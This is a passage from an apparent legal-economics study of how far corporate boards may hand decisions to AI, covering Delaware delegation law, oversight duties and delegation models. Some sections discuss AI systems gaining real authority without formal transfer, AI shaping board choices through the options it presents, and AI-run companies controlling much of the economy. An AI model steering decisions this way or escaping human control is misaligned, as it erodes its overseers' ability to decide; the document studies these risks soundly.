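Zhao's proposal keeps this distinction. An AI system would first discard unsuitable options and present the rest. The directors would then choose, deciding for themselves how far to rely on the AI's advice, and would disclose how they had responded to it. Zhao suggests that legislators might apply the duty only to listed companies or to certain kinds of decision, and would like a public authority to help enforce it. Zhao admits that collecting the data could be expensive and that directors who rely on AI may lose the skills to govern without it.

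Even so, such a duty could shift real authority to the AI. If the system discards forty of fifty possible warehouse sites before the board sees them, it has made most of the decision. The directors could prevent that by asking for the full list, but they may not ask if they are busy.

The duty to disclose would also make it uncomfortable for directors to disagree with the AI. If they overruled it and lost money, shareholders could use the written record against them, whereas directors who lost money by following it could say they had taken the best advice available. The business judgment rule would protect the board in either case if it had rational reasons, but cautious directors might prefer not to depend on that. Helleringer and Möslein report that in the few experiments so far, people have tended to rely entirely on AI advice, especially on questions involving a lot of numbers.

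Langenbucher cites studies in which people working with AI made worse decisions than AI did alone. If that were true of the retailer's board, investors would have a reason to want the directors to leave decisions to the AI. The duty to be informed does not require directors to do so, and the investors' lawyers would have to find another rule that does.

### Whether directors may rely on AI as they rely on experts

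A board that follows AI advice faces the opposite risk, that a court will find it relied on the advice blindly. Delaware law protects directors when they rely on people. Under Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, directors are "fully protected" if they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on "any other person" if they reasonably believe the subject is within that person's expertise and the company chose the person with reasonable care. For example, directors who meet these conditions are protected if they rely on an engineer who approves a warehouse roof that later collapses.

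An AI system is probably not a "person" in this sense. Petrin places AI tools outside the section, and Langenbucher observes that its wording assumes human advisers. Directors may still use AI, just as they use spreadsheets, which the section does not mention either, but they would have to rely on the ordinary business judgment rule, without the extra protection that comes with a qualified adviser.

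A company may be able to recover that protection by putting a person between the AI and the board. If the retailer's finance chief runs the forecast, checks it and presents it in a report, the directors are relying on an officer, and section 141(e) does cover that. But the finance chief has to understand the report. Trans Union's directors claimed the same protection for relying on Van Gorkom's twenty-minute talk, and the court refused because he did not know the essential terms of the agreement he was describing. It said directors are entitled only to "good faith, not blind, reliance". A finance chief who reads out an AI's conclusions and cannot answer questions about them would give the board no more protection than Van Gorkom did.

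Petrin suggests that directors treat AI much as they would an expert, choosing the system with reasonable care, asking it only about matters within its competence, using its answers in good faith and testing them against what they know from other sources.

An Australian judge gave similar advice in 2026, in a case about directors and executives of the casino company Star Entertainment. Petrin thinks it may be the first ruling anywhere to comment directly on directors' own use of AI. The judge did not object to directors using AI to navigate long board papers, and did not accept the papers' length as an excuse for failing to understand them. But the judge warned that directors who read AI summaries instead of the papers were taking a risk, and said boards should adopt a formal policy on AI rather than tolerate its private use. These remarks were not needed to decide the case, so they are guidance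 and not a binding rule.

### Owning the decision

Langenbucher thinks AI fits neither of company law's existing categories, the technical tool and the human expert. Directors may take advice, but the law expects them to reach their own judgment. They do this with a human expert by asking questions, and Langenbucher doubts they can do the same with AI.

When a company is deciding whether to go public, a statistician might predict its share price from the profits of similar listed companies, and could explain why investors pay more for higher profits. An AI system might find that share sales go better when the chief executive is good-looking, or when there are many coffee shops around the stock exchange. The directors would want to know why, and whether the pattern would hold next year, but a system that has only found a correlation cannot provide either answer. Language models can produce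 an answer, but Langenbucher does not regard that as a real conversation, because nobody can be sure that the answer describes how the system reached its result.

*Ownership and Trust* rejects some scholars' conclusion that directors should not use "black-box" AI, whose workings nobody can inspect. It gives the example of a drug company deciding whether to fund research based on protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. The directors need to know how reliable the predictions are, what it would cost to check them in a laboratory and how much the company would lose if they were wrong, but they do not need to know how AlphaFold made them. Directors weigh risks of that kind all the time. They would abdicate their authority only if they bound themselves to follow the AI whatever it recommended.

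The retailer could check a sales forecast for new shops by comparing earlier forecasts with what the shops went on to sell. It could not treat a system that screens job applicants the same way, because directors may gamble on a shop but may not discriminate against women, even if the profit would exceed the likely cost of the lawsuits. *Ownership and Trust* therefore predicts that courts will be strictest when a board has relied heavily on outside help for a decision over which the law gives it little discretion.

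German courts already require directors to check advice for themselves. In the Ision case of 2011, a company's executives had relied on a lawyer who sat on its supervisory board and whose firm was working on an issue of new shares. The lawyer's plan turned out to be illegal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the executives should have checked whether the advice was plausible, even though they were not legal experts.

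A plausibility check does not require directors to redo the expert's work or, in the case of AI, to rebuild the model. But if an AI system advised the retailer to open twenty shops in towns that were losing population, the directors should ask why, and they would be unwise to go ahead if nobody could explain it. German directors may thus be under pressure from one rule to consult AI and barred by another from simply accepting its advice.

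A board's records may not show whether it exercised its own judgment. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, argue that judges should keep deferring to directors only where AI assists human judgment rather than replacing it. They worry about the European Union's AI Act, which makes companies document how people supervise certain AI systems, though it does not regulate boards directly. A company can produce these documents even if nobody has thought about what the system recommended.

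### The duty to watch what AI does

Directors also have an oversight duty, which matters most when an AI system acts without anyone approving each step. It is known as the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention.

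The standard is low. Directors are liable only if they "utterly" failed to set up any controls, or set them up and then consciously failed to monitor them. But Delaware courts class that conduct as bad faith, and therefore a breach of the duty of loyalty, so a charter cannot shield directors from damages. Trusting AI can therefore be more dangerous for directors than ignoring it, because a board that knowingly lets its pricing system break the law is disloyal, while one that never considers AI pricing is at worst careless.

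Two later cases show how a board can fail at oversight. Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) arose after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed because, on the facts alleged, the board had left food safety to managers, with no committee for it and no regular process for discussing it. Food safety was the most important legal risk for Blue Bell, which made only ice cream.

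The Boeing case of 2021 involved automated software on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, and the Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to sue the directors. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly, and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

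In the McDonald's case of 2023, shareholders accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment among staff. The Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight, mainly for their own part of the business. It later dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings they received. At the retailer, the duty would fall first on whoever runs pricing, and that person could not defend themselves by saying that the software had made the decisions.

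The duty does not cover every loss that AI might cause. In 2009 Chandler, who later decided the craigslist case, dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages. He declined to use the oversight duty to punish them for misjudging a business risk. If the retailer's AI set prices too low and lost $50 million, a claim under Caremark would probably fail. A claim would be more likely to succeed if the AI had charged customers more than the advertised price, regulators had written to the board about it, and the directors had done nothing.

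Directors will find it harder to say that they could not have foreseen such problems. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false information from the chatbot on its website, and American courts have allowed suits over chatbots and self-driving cars to go ahead. Petrin argues that once a type of harm has led to successful lawsuits, directors of companies that use similar systems have been warned about it. Petrin also argues that the less predictable an AI system is, the harder it is for shareholders to prove that directors knew what it might do.

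AI can also help directors meet the oversight duty. Helleringer and Möslein suggest it could estimate where employees are most likely to break the rules, or monitor their behaviour for signs that they have. They think courts may come to expect such tools. Under the present standard that would take some time, since a company with a working compliance department has not utterly failed to monitor its employees, even if it uses no AI.

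A board that installs such a tool also takes on a new risk. Suppose the tool sends the retailer's compliance staff 10,000 alerts a month and they can investigate only 300. If one of the other 9,700 concerned a real crime, a shareholder could show that the company had received a warning. The directors would probably avoid liability if they had approved a sensible way of choosing which alerts to investigate, but they would be more exposed if they had done nothing despite knowing that the staff were overwhelmed.

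### Suits over exaggerated AI claims

Investors can more easily sue a company for exaggerating its AI than for refusing to adopt any. American securities law lets investors recover losses if a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important and the share price fell when the truth came out. They sue for their own losses, so they do not need the board's permission, and the business judgment rule does not protect a false statement.

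Regulators and prosecutors have brought cases of this kind too. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud, alleging that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when workers were doing it by hand.

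The court cases that Petrin discusses concern harm that AI systems caused, or how people relied on them. None concerns a board that declined to use AI. A lawsuit that shareholders filed against Apple in June 2025 comes closer, because they complained that the company had been slow to add advanced AI to its voice assistant, Siri. But they sued over allegedly misleading statements about how soon the new features would be ready, not over the delay itself.

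The retailer's directors could therefore keep their human buyers and say so without giving investors grounds for a suit of this kind. They would face much more legal risk if they kept the buyers but told investors that AI was setting the prices.

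## How much authority the law lets a board hand over

A Delaware board can let AI do nearly all the work of running a company, provided the directors remain free to overrule it. But the directors probably cannot promise to do whatever it decides. The law may therefore hinder investors who want to put AI formally in charge.

### What the statute requires

Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code puts the board in charge of the business, except where the statute itself or the company's charter says otherwise. If the charter gives some of the board's powers to another "person or persons", they take on the duties that go with those powers.

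A charter can add qualifications for directors, but section 141(b) has no exception to the rule that they must be human. A Delaware company therefore could not copy the Kazakh state fund that has given an AI system a seat on its board. A human director also could not send an AI to vote in their place. In Lippman v. Kehoe Stenograph (1915), the Court of Chancery held that directors cannot act by proxy, partly because the absent director would miss the discussion.

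Section 142 does not require officers to be human. A company must have enough officers to sign formal documents and stock certificates, and one of them must keep a record of meetings. The bylaws or a board resolution sets their titles and duties. On the wording alone, a board could name an AI system as chief executive by resolution.

Giving an AI system the title of chief executive would probably have little legal effect. An AI system cannot own property, make a contract in its own right or be sued. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A court would probably regard the AI as the company's software, and hold the directors and human officers responsible for how they used it. Federal law requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial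 reports, so the retailer would probably keep a human chief executive to sign them, even if the AI made most of the decisions.

The charter exception in section 141(a) allows more authority to be handed over, but it has limits. In Lehrman v. Cohen (1966), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a charter provision that let a company's general counsel break deadlocks on the board. But a charter cannot override the mandatory parts of the statute, for example by giving directors permanent tenure. Software is probably not a "person" who can receive the board's powers, just as it is probably not one of the experts on whom directors may rely. A charter might instead give power over prices to a separate company whose own rules require it to follow the software, though this arrangement appears to be untested.

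Shareholders could not impose such a charter by themselves, because the board must propose an amendment before they can vote on it. They would first have to elect directors who wanted one.

### Delegation and abdication

Boards delegate most decisions, and may lawfully do so unless they give up the power to supervise a decision and take it back. The test for this abdication comes from Abercrombie v. Davies, a dispute at a company with ten shareholders. Six of them had chosen eight directors, a majority of the board, and wanted the eight to vote as a block. If seven of the eight agreed, all eight would vote that way, and otherwise an arbitrator would decide. The six shareholders also promised to remove any director who voted differently.

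In 1956 Chancellor Seitz of the Court of Chancery struck down the voting arrangement, refusing to enforce agreements that relieve directors "in a very substantial way" of their duty to use their own judgment. The Delaware Supreme Court invalidated the whole agreement in 1957 on another ground, without ruling on this point. It has since repeatedly endorsed Seitz's test, according to *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024), a Court of Chancery opinion that surveys the cases on abdication.

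Replacing the arbitrator with an AI system would not make such an agreement valid. Shareholders may vote out directors who ignore the AI, but under Seitz's ruling they may not bind themselves in advance to remove any director who does.

A contract that makes it expensive for directors to use their authority does not necessarily take that authority away. In Grimes v. Donald, a chief executive could leave with up to $20 million if he decided in good faith that the board had unreasonably interfered with his management. Chancellor Allen called the term "ill-conceived" in 1995 but upheld it, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision in 1996. The court reasoned that every business decision limits later ones. A company that has chosen to make bricks, for example, is less free to make bottles. The complaint did not show that the payment was large enough, given the company's finances, to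 stop the board from dismissing him.

In Politan v. Masimo (2023), by contrast, the court let a suit proceed where a chief executive could claim as much as $1 billion if a third of the board changed. An AI supplier could therefore charge the retailer $20 million for ending its contract early without raising much doubt about who was in control. A $1 billion fee, more than three years of the retailer's profit, would be harder to defend, although courts have been reluctant to apply the rule to ordinary commercial contracts.

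### Decisions the board has not seen

Judges have been especially strict when directors bind a company to someone else's decision before knowing what it is. In Field v. Carlisle (1949), a board agreed to exchange shares at a ratio that an appraiser would choose within set limits. The court held that the directors had to make the final decision themselves. In Clarke Memorial College v. Monaghan Land (1969), the court also ruled against a board that let two officers decide whether to sell all the company's assets, and on what terms, as long as they got a minimum price.

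So a board cannot hand an AI system a decision that directors must make themselves, even if it limits what the system may do. The retailer can let AI change weekly prices within 10% of a reference price, because its board never had to set them. It cannot let AI sell the whole business to anyone who offers more than $4.8 billion, because the directors must make that decision themselves.

Delaware's legislature has since relaxed the rule for share issues and mergers. Directors can now tie the price to facts outside the agreement, including a decision made by someone else. An AI valuation might qualify, but the board would still have to approve the deal and how the price is set.

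Two cases about management companies suggest what separates a lawful AI manager from an unlawful one. In Canal Capital v. French (1992), a board hired a firm to manage the company's investments and could cancel the contract at any time. The court found no improper delegation. In the Bally's Grand case (1997), a management company had "uninterrupted control" of a casino that was its client's only asset. The client's board could not unreasonably reject the budgets and could end the contract only if a lawyer advised that keeping it would breach the directors' duties. The court allowed a shareholder to challenge the arrangement because the lawyer would decide whether the manager stayed.

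Shareholders face limits as well. In a 2008 case about the software company CA, the Delaware Supreme Court held that bylaws may regulate how directors reach a decision but may not dictate the decision. Shareholders might therefore be able to pass a bylaw requiring the retailer's board to obtain an AI forecast before it approves a warehouse, but they could not require the board to follow the forecast.

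Shareholders could not use a bylaw to install an AI chief executive. In Gorman v. Salamone (2015), holders of a majority of the votes adopted a bylaw that let them replace the chief executive, then used it. The court invalidated the bylaw because choosing who runs the company is one of the board's main tasks.

### The Moelis dispute

Founders and large investors often obtain power over a board by contract. Ken Moelis signed such an agreement with his investment bank, Moelis & Company, in April 2014, the day before its shares began trading. The board needed his prior written approval for eighteen kinds of action, including adopting a budget, paying a dividend, borrowing more than $20 million, and appointing or removing senior officers. Other terms helped him keep a majority of the board. By the time a court ruled on the agreement, he owned about 6.5% of the equity, but special shares gave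 him 40% of the votes.

In February 2024 Laster struck down most of the provisions a shareholder had challenged. He distinguished agreements about a company's internal government from ordinary commercial contracts, such as loans and supply agreements, which section 141(a) does not restrict. Moelis's agreement had no underlying commercial deal, most of the disputed terms bound the board itself, and the directors could not end it. Laster then applied Seitz's test and concluded that, with the eighteen approval requirements in place, "the Board is not really a board". He thought that giving Moelis a veto instead would have made no difference, because someone who can block almost everything a board does has the power to decide.

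Many companies had similar agreements, and the legislature changed the law within months. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, in force since August 2024, lets a company make contracts with current or prospective shareholders "notwithstanding" section 141(a). The company can promise to take or avoid specified actions, or to get someone's consent before acting. A court will not enforce a promise that conflicts with the charter, or one that Delaware law would forbid even in a charter. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* explains that the new section did not apply to the Moelis case, which was already under way.

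In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling because the shareholder had sued too late. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery on Significant Governance Case* (Stark, 2026) explains that the decision depended on whether the agreement was void or voidable. An act is void if the company could not lawfully have done it by any route, and a late challenge can still succeed. If the company could have done it properly, the act is only voidable, and a challenger must sue in time. Moelis could have obtained the same powers through the charter, so his agreement was at most voidable. The shareholder had waited almost nine years to sue, and the limit for comparable claims is three years.

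*Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the agreement violated section 141(a), so Laster's account of what a board may give away remains a useful guide, but not a settled one. In June 2026, in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, a similar case about an insurance company, Laster (2026) welcomed the Supreme Court's narrower idea of a void act. He had long worried that one void act could invalidate later acts that depended on it.

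### A contract to follow an AI's decisions

Suppose the retailer signs a ten-year contract with an AI supplier, under which the board must adopt whatever budget the system proposes. Buying the software is an ordinary commercial transaction, but dictating how directors vote on the budget concerns internal governance. If the supplier has no stake in the company and is not about to buy one, section 122(18) does not cover the contract, and the clause would be invalid under Laster's reasoning. But if a charter could lawfully have imposed the same obligation, the clause would only be voidable, so a shareholder who waited much more than three years to challenge it might lose.

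An investor could get further than the supplier. Suppose the fund with 6% of the shares offers to drop its proxy contest if the retailer promises to follow the AI's prices and budgets. Section 122(18) covers contracts with shareholders and lets the board accept an investor's restraint as consideration. But a court would have to decide whether "whatever the system recommends" is an action "specified in the contract", as the section requires, and whether a charter could contain the same promise, which is unclear.

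The directors would keep some control even if the promise were valid. According to the bill's official synopsis, they still owe fiduciary duties when they decide whether to sign such a contract and whether to perform it. If the AI proposed a ruinous budget, they could refuse it, but the fund could then sue the company for breach of contract.

Such a contract would turn practical compulsion into legal compulsion. The board would sign to avoid losing an election, and the fund could enforce the promise in court long after the election. The board's obligation would come from the agreement rather than from any general duty to use AI.

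Directors who oppose AI cannot easily bind their successors either. In Quickturn v. Shapiro (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a poison pill that barred newly elected directors, for six months, from cancelling it to help a hostile bidder. A board that expected to lose a proxy contest would have similar trouble if it ordered its successors to keep human price-setters. It could instead offer the price-setters long employment contracts. These are normally commercial agreements, but a court might ask whether the directors signed them to protect their own seats.

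### Four designs for the retailer

The retailer is legally safest if AI drafts the prices and the budget and the board decides. In Emerald Partners v. Berlin (2001), the Court of Chancery accepted that directors could ask a financial adviser to recommend the terms of a share exchange because the directors kept the decision. The retailer's board could do the same with an AI system, as long as the directors understood what they were approving.

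An AI chief executive that the board can switch off is probably lawful too, if a human holds the formal office. The investment manager in the Canal Capital case is the closest parallel. The directors would still have to make the decisions the statute reserves for them, such as recommending a merger, and their oversight duty would require them to monitor the system.

The directors would also need to be able to use the switch. After several years the retailer might have nobody left who could set prices for thousands of products, and turning the system off could empty its shelves. A shareholder might argue that the board had abdicated in practice, as in the Masimo case. The directors could reply that every company comes to depend on its suppliers, and that the Grimes decision lets boards make choices that are costly to reverse. That reply would probably succeed in court, but the system would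 still be hard to turn off.

A board that always approves what the AI proposes is harder to judge. Laster distinguishes directors who freely choose to follow a chief executive's advice from directors whom a contract requires to follow it. Two hundred approvals in a row would not prove abdication, because the proposals might all have been good. But directors must still think about what they approve. The Court of Chancery has let suits proceed against Disney's directors, who allegedly left an executive's pay to the chief executive, and against Pattern Energy's directors, who allegedly did not review a shareholder document prepared by officers with conflicts of interest.

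The directors cannot avoid the work by approving everything in advance. Section 141(f) of the Delaware Code lets them sign a consent that takes effect when a later event occurs, but the event must occur within 60 days, and they can withdraw the consent until it takes effect. They could agree to buy a particular site if next month's sales forecast passes a set level, but they could not give standing approval to every site the system might choose.

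If the minutes record a presentation and a few questions, a shareholder would struggle to prove that nobody had exercised judgment. Courts can therefore stop a board from signing away its formal authority much more easily than they can detect that it has lost its authority in practice.

A contract or charter that obliges the board to follow the AI is the riskiest design. A contract with a supplier would probably fail if someone challenged it in time. A contract with a shareholder might survive under section 122(18). A charter provision has a better basis in the statute, especially if it gives the power to a legal person, but the company would still need human directors.

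Small private companies have a clearer option. Under the Delaware Code's *Agreements restricting discretion of directors* (2023), shareholders with a majority of the votes in a close corporation can agree to restrict the board's discretion. A close corporation is a company with few shareholders that has chosen this status in its charter. The agreement can include an outsider, such as an AI supplier. It moves responsibility from the directors to the shareholders who sign, so shareholders who bind the company to an AI system could be liable for the result.

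### Companies run by software

People who want software to run a business can also form a limited liability company (LLC) instead of a corporation. An LLC protects its owners from the company's debts much as a corporation does, but it needs no board. Its owners, called members, decide in an operating agreement how it will be managed, and Delaware lets them waive most fiduciary duties.

Bayern argued in 2015 that this freedom already lets software control a company. A founder could write an operating agreement that requires the LLC to do what a program decides, and then withdraw, leaving no human members. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) warned that criminals would find such companies useful, and that states would be slow to prevent them because states compete for the fees new companies pay.

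The main legal objection to Bayern's scheme is that LLC statutes generally dissolve a company that loses all its members, unless it admits a new one within a set period. The scheme is more secure if a human member stays, but that member can usually change the agreement. A listed retailer would also need its shareholders' approval to become an LLC, and they might not want to give up their right to elect directors. It could more easily set up an LLC to run its pricing, but the retailer would own that LLC, and its board would still be responsible for supervising the investment.

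In *Boards-R-Us* (2014), Bainbridge and Henderson proposed that companies hire a professional firm to act as their board, as they already hire auditors. The firm would employ specialists and have its own money and reputation at risk. Such a firm could use AI for most of its work, though they were not proposing AI directors. Delaware law blocks the proposal because it requires directors to be human. The main objection is that shareholders might not know who inside the firm had made a decision, which would blur responsibility. If one firm served hundreds of companies, it could also make the same mistake at all of them.

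Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) suggests letting AI systems serve as independent directors alongside humans. Outside directors often rely on managers for information and may owe their seats to them, whereas an AI system has no friendships. But a court cannot make an AI system pay damages, and the system has no career to lose. It may also favour whoever built or configured it, so it may not be neutral even if it is independent of the chief executive.

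In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of legal entity that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The owner would give an AI manager a digital key, and the manager could give other systems narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A public registry would record the owners and let a bank check whether a system had permission to make a payment.

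The proposal is mainly about liability. When an AI agent caused harm, victims could find the A-corp behind it and the A-corp's human owner. The owner would normally lose no more than they had invested. Arbel and colleagues also expect the AI managers to obey the law, because damages would use up resources the managers need for their own goals. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to act through an A-corp. Wyoming and Tennessee have taken a step in this direction by recognising organisations that an algorithm can govern.

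Arbel and colleagues discuss the main objection to A-corps, which is that successful ones could leave AI systems in control of much of the economy. They reply that AI will earn large profits under any legal arrangement, and that voters could tax A-corps or ban them from critical sectors. This assumes that voters will keep their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt in *Gradual Disempowerment* because governments may be less attentive to citizens whose work and taxes they no longer depend on. An owner could also withdraw an A-corp's money and close it, but would have little reason to if it were profitable.

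### Britain and Germany

British law allows a board to hand over more authority than Delaware's general rule does. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one human director, but the others can be companies. Parliament passed a ban on most corporate directors in 2015, but ministers had not brought it into force a decade later. A British company could therefore appoint a firm like the one Bainbridge and Henderson describe to its board, as long as at least one director is human. It could not appoint an AI system, because an AI system is not a legal person.

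Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. They do not breach that duty by acting as the company's constitution authorises, or by acting under an agreement the company has properly made that restricts their future discretion. A British board could probably sign a contract to use the prices an AI sets, provided it took reasonable care and believed the contract would promote the company's success.

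The AI's supplier would also take a risk, because British law treats a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow as a "shadow director", who can owe duties to the company. Professional advice does not count as instruction, so the supplier's position would depend largely on whether it was advising the board or in effect giving it orders through the software.

German law is stricter than Delaware's. Section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act requires the management board to run the company on its own responsibility and allows only human beings with full legal capacity to serve on it. A company's articles can depart from the Act only where the Act expressly permits, so Germany has no equivalent of Delaware's broad charter exception. Board members can use AI to prepare decisions and handle routine work, but they must lead the company themselves, and shareholders cannot order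 them to hand that role over.

Shareholders have more power in a German private limited company, or GmbH. Its managing directors must also be human, but the shareholders can give them binding instructions, including to use the AI's prices.

A buyer can gain similar power over a stock corporation through a domination agreement, which needs approval from three-quarters of the share capital represented at the vote. The buyer can then give the management board instructions, even some that harm the company, if they benefit the wider group. A buyer who took over a German retailer could use such an agreement to impose AI pricing that the managers had refused, but would have to cover the retailer's annual losses while the agreement lasted.

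## Economic models of delegation, competition and takeovers

Company law leaves most boards free to hand decisions to AI or keep them, so their choice depends largely on which is more profitable. Long before AI, economists studied when someone with the power to make a decision should leave it to someone who knows more. Their answers suggest that a board can lose effective control to an AI system without giving up any legal power. Economic models of takeovers can also be used to calculate how much a company must lose by refusing AI before an outsider can profit from removing its board.

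### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, asked why people with the right to decide so often approve whatever their subordinates propose. Their model has a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as a manager, who must choose one of several projects. The projects look identical at first and at least one would be a disaster, so neither wants to pick at random. Each can investigate what the projects are worth, and will learn either everything or nothing. More work raises the chance of learning everything. The principal wants profit, while the agent wants an easier job or a better career and, in the basic version of the model, does not respond to bonuses.

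A principal who knows what the projects are worth picks the most profitable one. If only the agent knows, the principal approves the agent's proposal, because it should bring some profit and a guess might bring ruin. The agent then has real authority, although the principal keeps the formal right to refuse. Before the cost of the principal's own work, the expected profit is:

Keeping formal authority: E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

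Delegating it: e × α × B + (1 − e) × E × B

B is the profit from the principal's favourite project. E is the chance that the principal learns what the projects are worth, and e is the chance that the agent does. α is the fraction of B that the principal can expect from the agent's favourite project.

Delegation makes the agent work harder at studying the projects, because the principal can no longer overrule the agent's choice, but it also stops the principal from correcting a bad one. Aghion and Tirole conclude that principals should delegate decisions that matter little to them or on which they trust the agent, and keep those they know well from experience.

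AI changes the trade-off, because an AI system's effort does not fall when a board might overrule it. If E and e are the same whoever holds formal authority, the first formula exceeds the second by E × e × (1 − α) × B, which is never negative. The usual reason for giving a manager formal authority therefore doesn't apply to an AI system.

Suppose the retailer's best possible budget would add $30 million to profit. The AI finds its own preferred budget 90% of the time, and that budget is worth 90% as much to the company as the best one. The directors have a 20% chance of understanding the options well enough to judge them. Keeping the right to refuse is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × $30 million, or $540,000 a year.

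The directors may still stop using that right. Compared with approving everything, a review that always revealed the best budget would gain them (1 − α × e) × B, or $5.7 million. If the AI improves until both of its 90% figures reach 99%, the gain falls to about $600,000, and a review that costs $1 million a year is no longer worth it. As the AI improves, the directors have less reason to read what they sign, and real authority passes to the AI without anyone deciding to transfer it.

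Aghion and Tirole show that a principal who supervises many subordinates learns less about each, and that one who must launch a product before it becomes obsolete investigates only briefly. The retailer must set many prices quickly each week, so managers will probably stop checking them long before the board stops reading the capital budget.

In the basic model, the principal can safely approve proposals unread only because the agent's favourite project never loses the principal money. Aghion and Tirole note that the principal may need to keep formal authority if the agent could otherwise impose very bad decisions. A board that thinks its AI might propose a ruinous budget therefore has reason to keep its veto and to read the budget before approving it.

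### Experts with aims of their own

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares two options for a principal whose agent knows more but has different aims. The principal can ask the agent for advice and then decide, or let the agent decide. Foerster and Habermacher describe this as a choice between losing information and losing control. Dessein found that delegation is better unless the difference in aims is large compared with the principal's uncertainty.

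An invented example shows why advice can be so poor. Suppose the right number of new shops for the retailer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size. An expert knows the right number but always wants ten more. If the board lets the expert decide, it gets ten too many.

If the board asks for a number instead, the expert will exaggerate and the board will discount the answer. The expert can credibly tell the board only whether the right number is above or below 30. The board then opens 65 shops if it is above and 15 if it is below. An expert who knows that the right number is exactly 30 would like 40, halfway between 15 and 65, so the expert has no reason to lie about which side of 30 the number falls on. The board's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 18 shops. If it ignored the expert and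 always opened 50, the typical error would be 29. The board therefore does best by letting the expert decide, as long as the expert wants fewer than about 29 shops too many.

Dessein also found that a principal who delegates to an expert but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict between the principal's aims and the expert's is extreme. An expert who fears a veto proposes what the principal will accept, so the proposal reveals less of what the expert knows. Supporters of AI management could use this finding to argue against human sign-off.

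But the argument depends on the expert distorting its advice to get its way. A forecasting system with no preference about the number of shops can give the board an undistorted estimate, so the board loses nothing by keeping the decision. If the system does have a preference, the board should delegate only if it knows the preference is mild, which is difficult to find out.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, examined the preferences an AI system gets from its supplier. Suppliers use alignment training to fit a model to values such as safety and honesty, and a company that buys the model can change its instructions but not this training. Park gave four models twenty business scenarios with two options each, and tested whether changed circumstances would make them reverse their recommendations. The models were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Meta's Llama before and after alignment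 training. The training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation, and GPT and Claude were about as rigid as the trained Llama, or more so. The training also changed whose interests came first when Park asked the models to rank stakeholders.

A retailer that lets a supplier's AI draw up its budget may also let the supplier influence how the retailer weighs staff against shareholders. Park argues that an AI system can gain real authority in this way while managers keep the formal sign-off, because the system chooses which options they see and how to present them. The results do not cover companies that run a model themselves and control its training.

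### Dividing authority between a person and an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds an AI system to Aghion and Tirole's model. The principal can give the decision to the AI, whose choices are closer to what the principal wants, or to a human agent, who can learn useful things by making an effort. The human makes more effort if they will get to decide, so giving the decision to the AI gets the principal a better-aligned choice but less human effort.

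When that effort is valuable, the principal is more likely to let the human decide. The principal may even invest less in making the AI reliable, or adopt a biased one, so that the human cannot simply rely on it. At the retailer, buyers who knew the AI would set every price might stop visiting suppliers and rival shops, and the company would lose what they learned from those visits. The case for human authority disappears if the AI can learn the same things by itself.

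*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) describes a model by Zhong (2025) that weighs the errors a further decision-maker corrects against the new ones it introduces. The AI is typically best as the final decision-maker in this model, a result less favourable to people, and the retailer's pricing manager would therefore advise the AI.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. Companies may do the same, which can be sensible if human judgment takes more time than the improvement is worth.

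Fagan expects the need for human oversight to shrink as machines get better at checking decisions as well as making them. Nobody asks an accountant to check a pocket calculator's results by hand, for example. At a company that sells automated tax advice, the directors might at first have to decide whether human specialists should check each update. Once the software was better than the specialists, the directors could meet their duties by making sure it stayed better, perhaps just by keeping it up to date.

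Fagan also suggests that owners could split up a business and automate the parts that fixed rules can govern, as the retailer might do with its weekly prices. The article is mainly about who should own AI that nobody can trace to an owner, so its account of how oversight disappears is an untested premise.

### AI in the chief executive's hands

Authority can also move from the board to a chief executive who uses AI. Ferreira and Li model a chief executive who looks for deals and tries to assess them. If the chief executive cannot assess a deal, they can ask the board for help, but asking reveals the failure and may lead the board to appoint a replacement. Shareholders choose a board somewhat friendly to the chief executive and pay a bonus for success to encourage the chief executive to ask.

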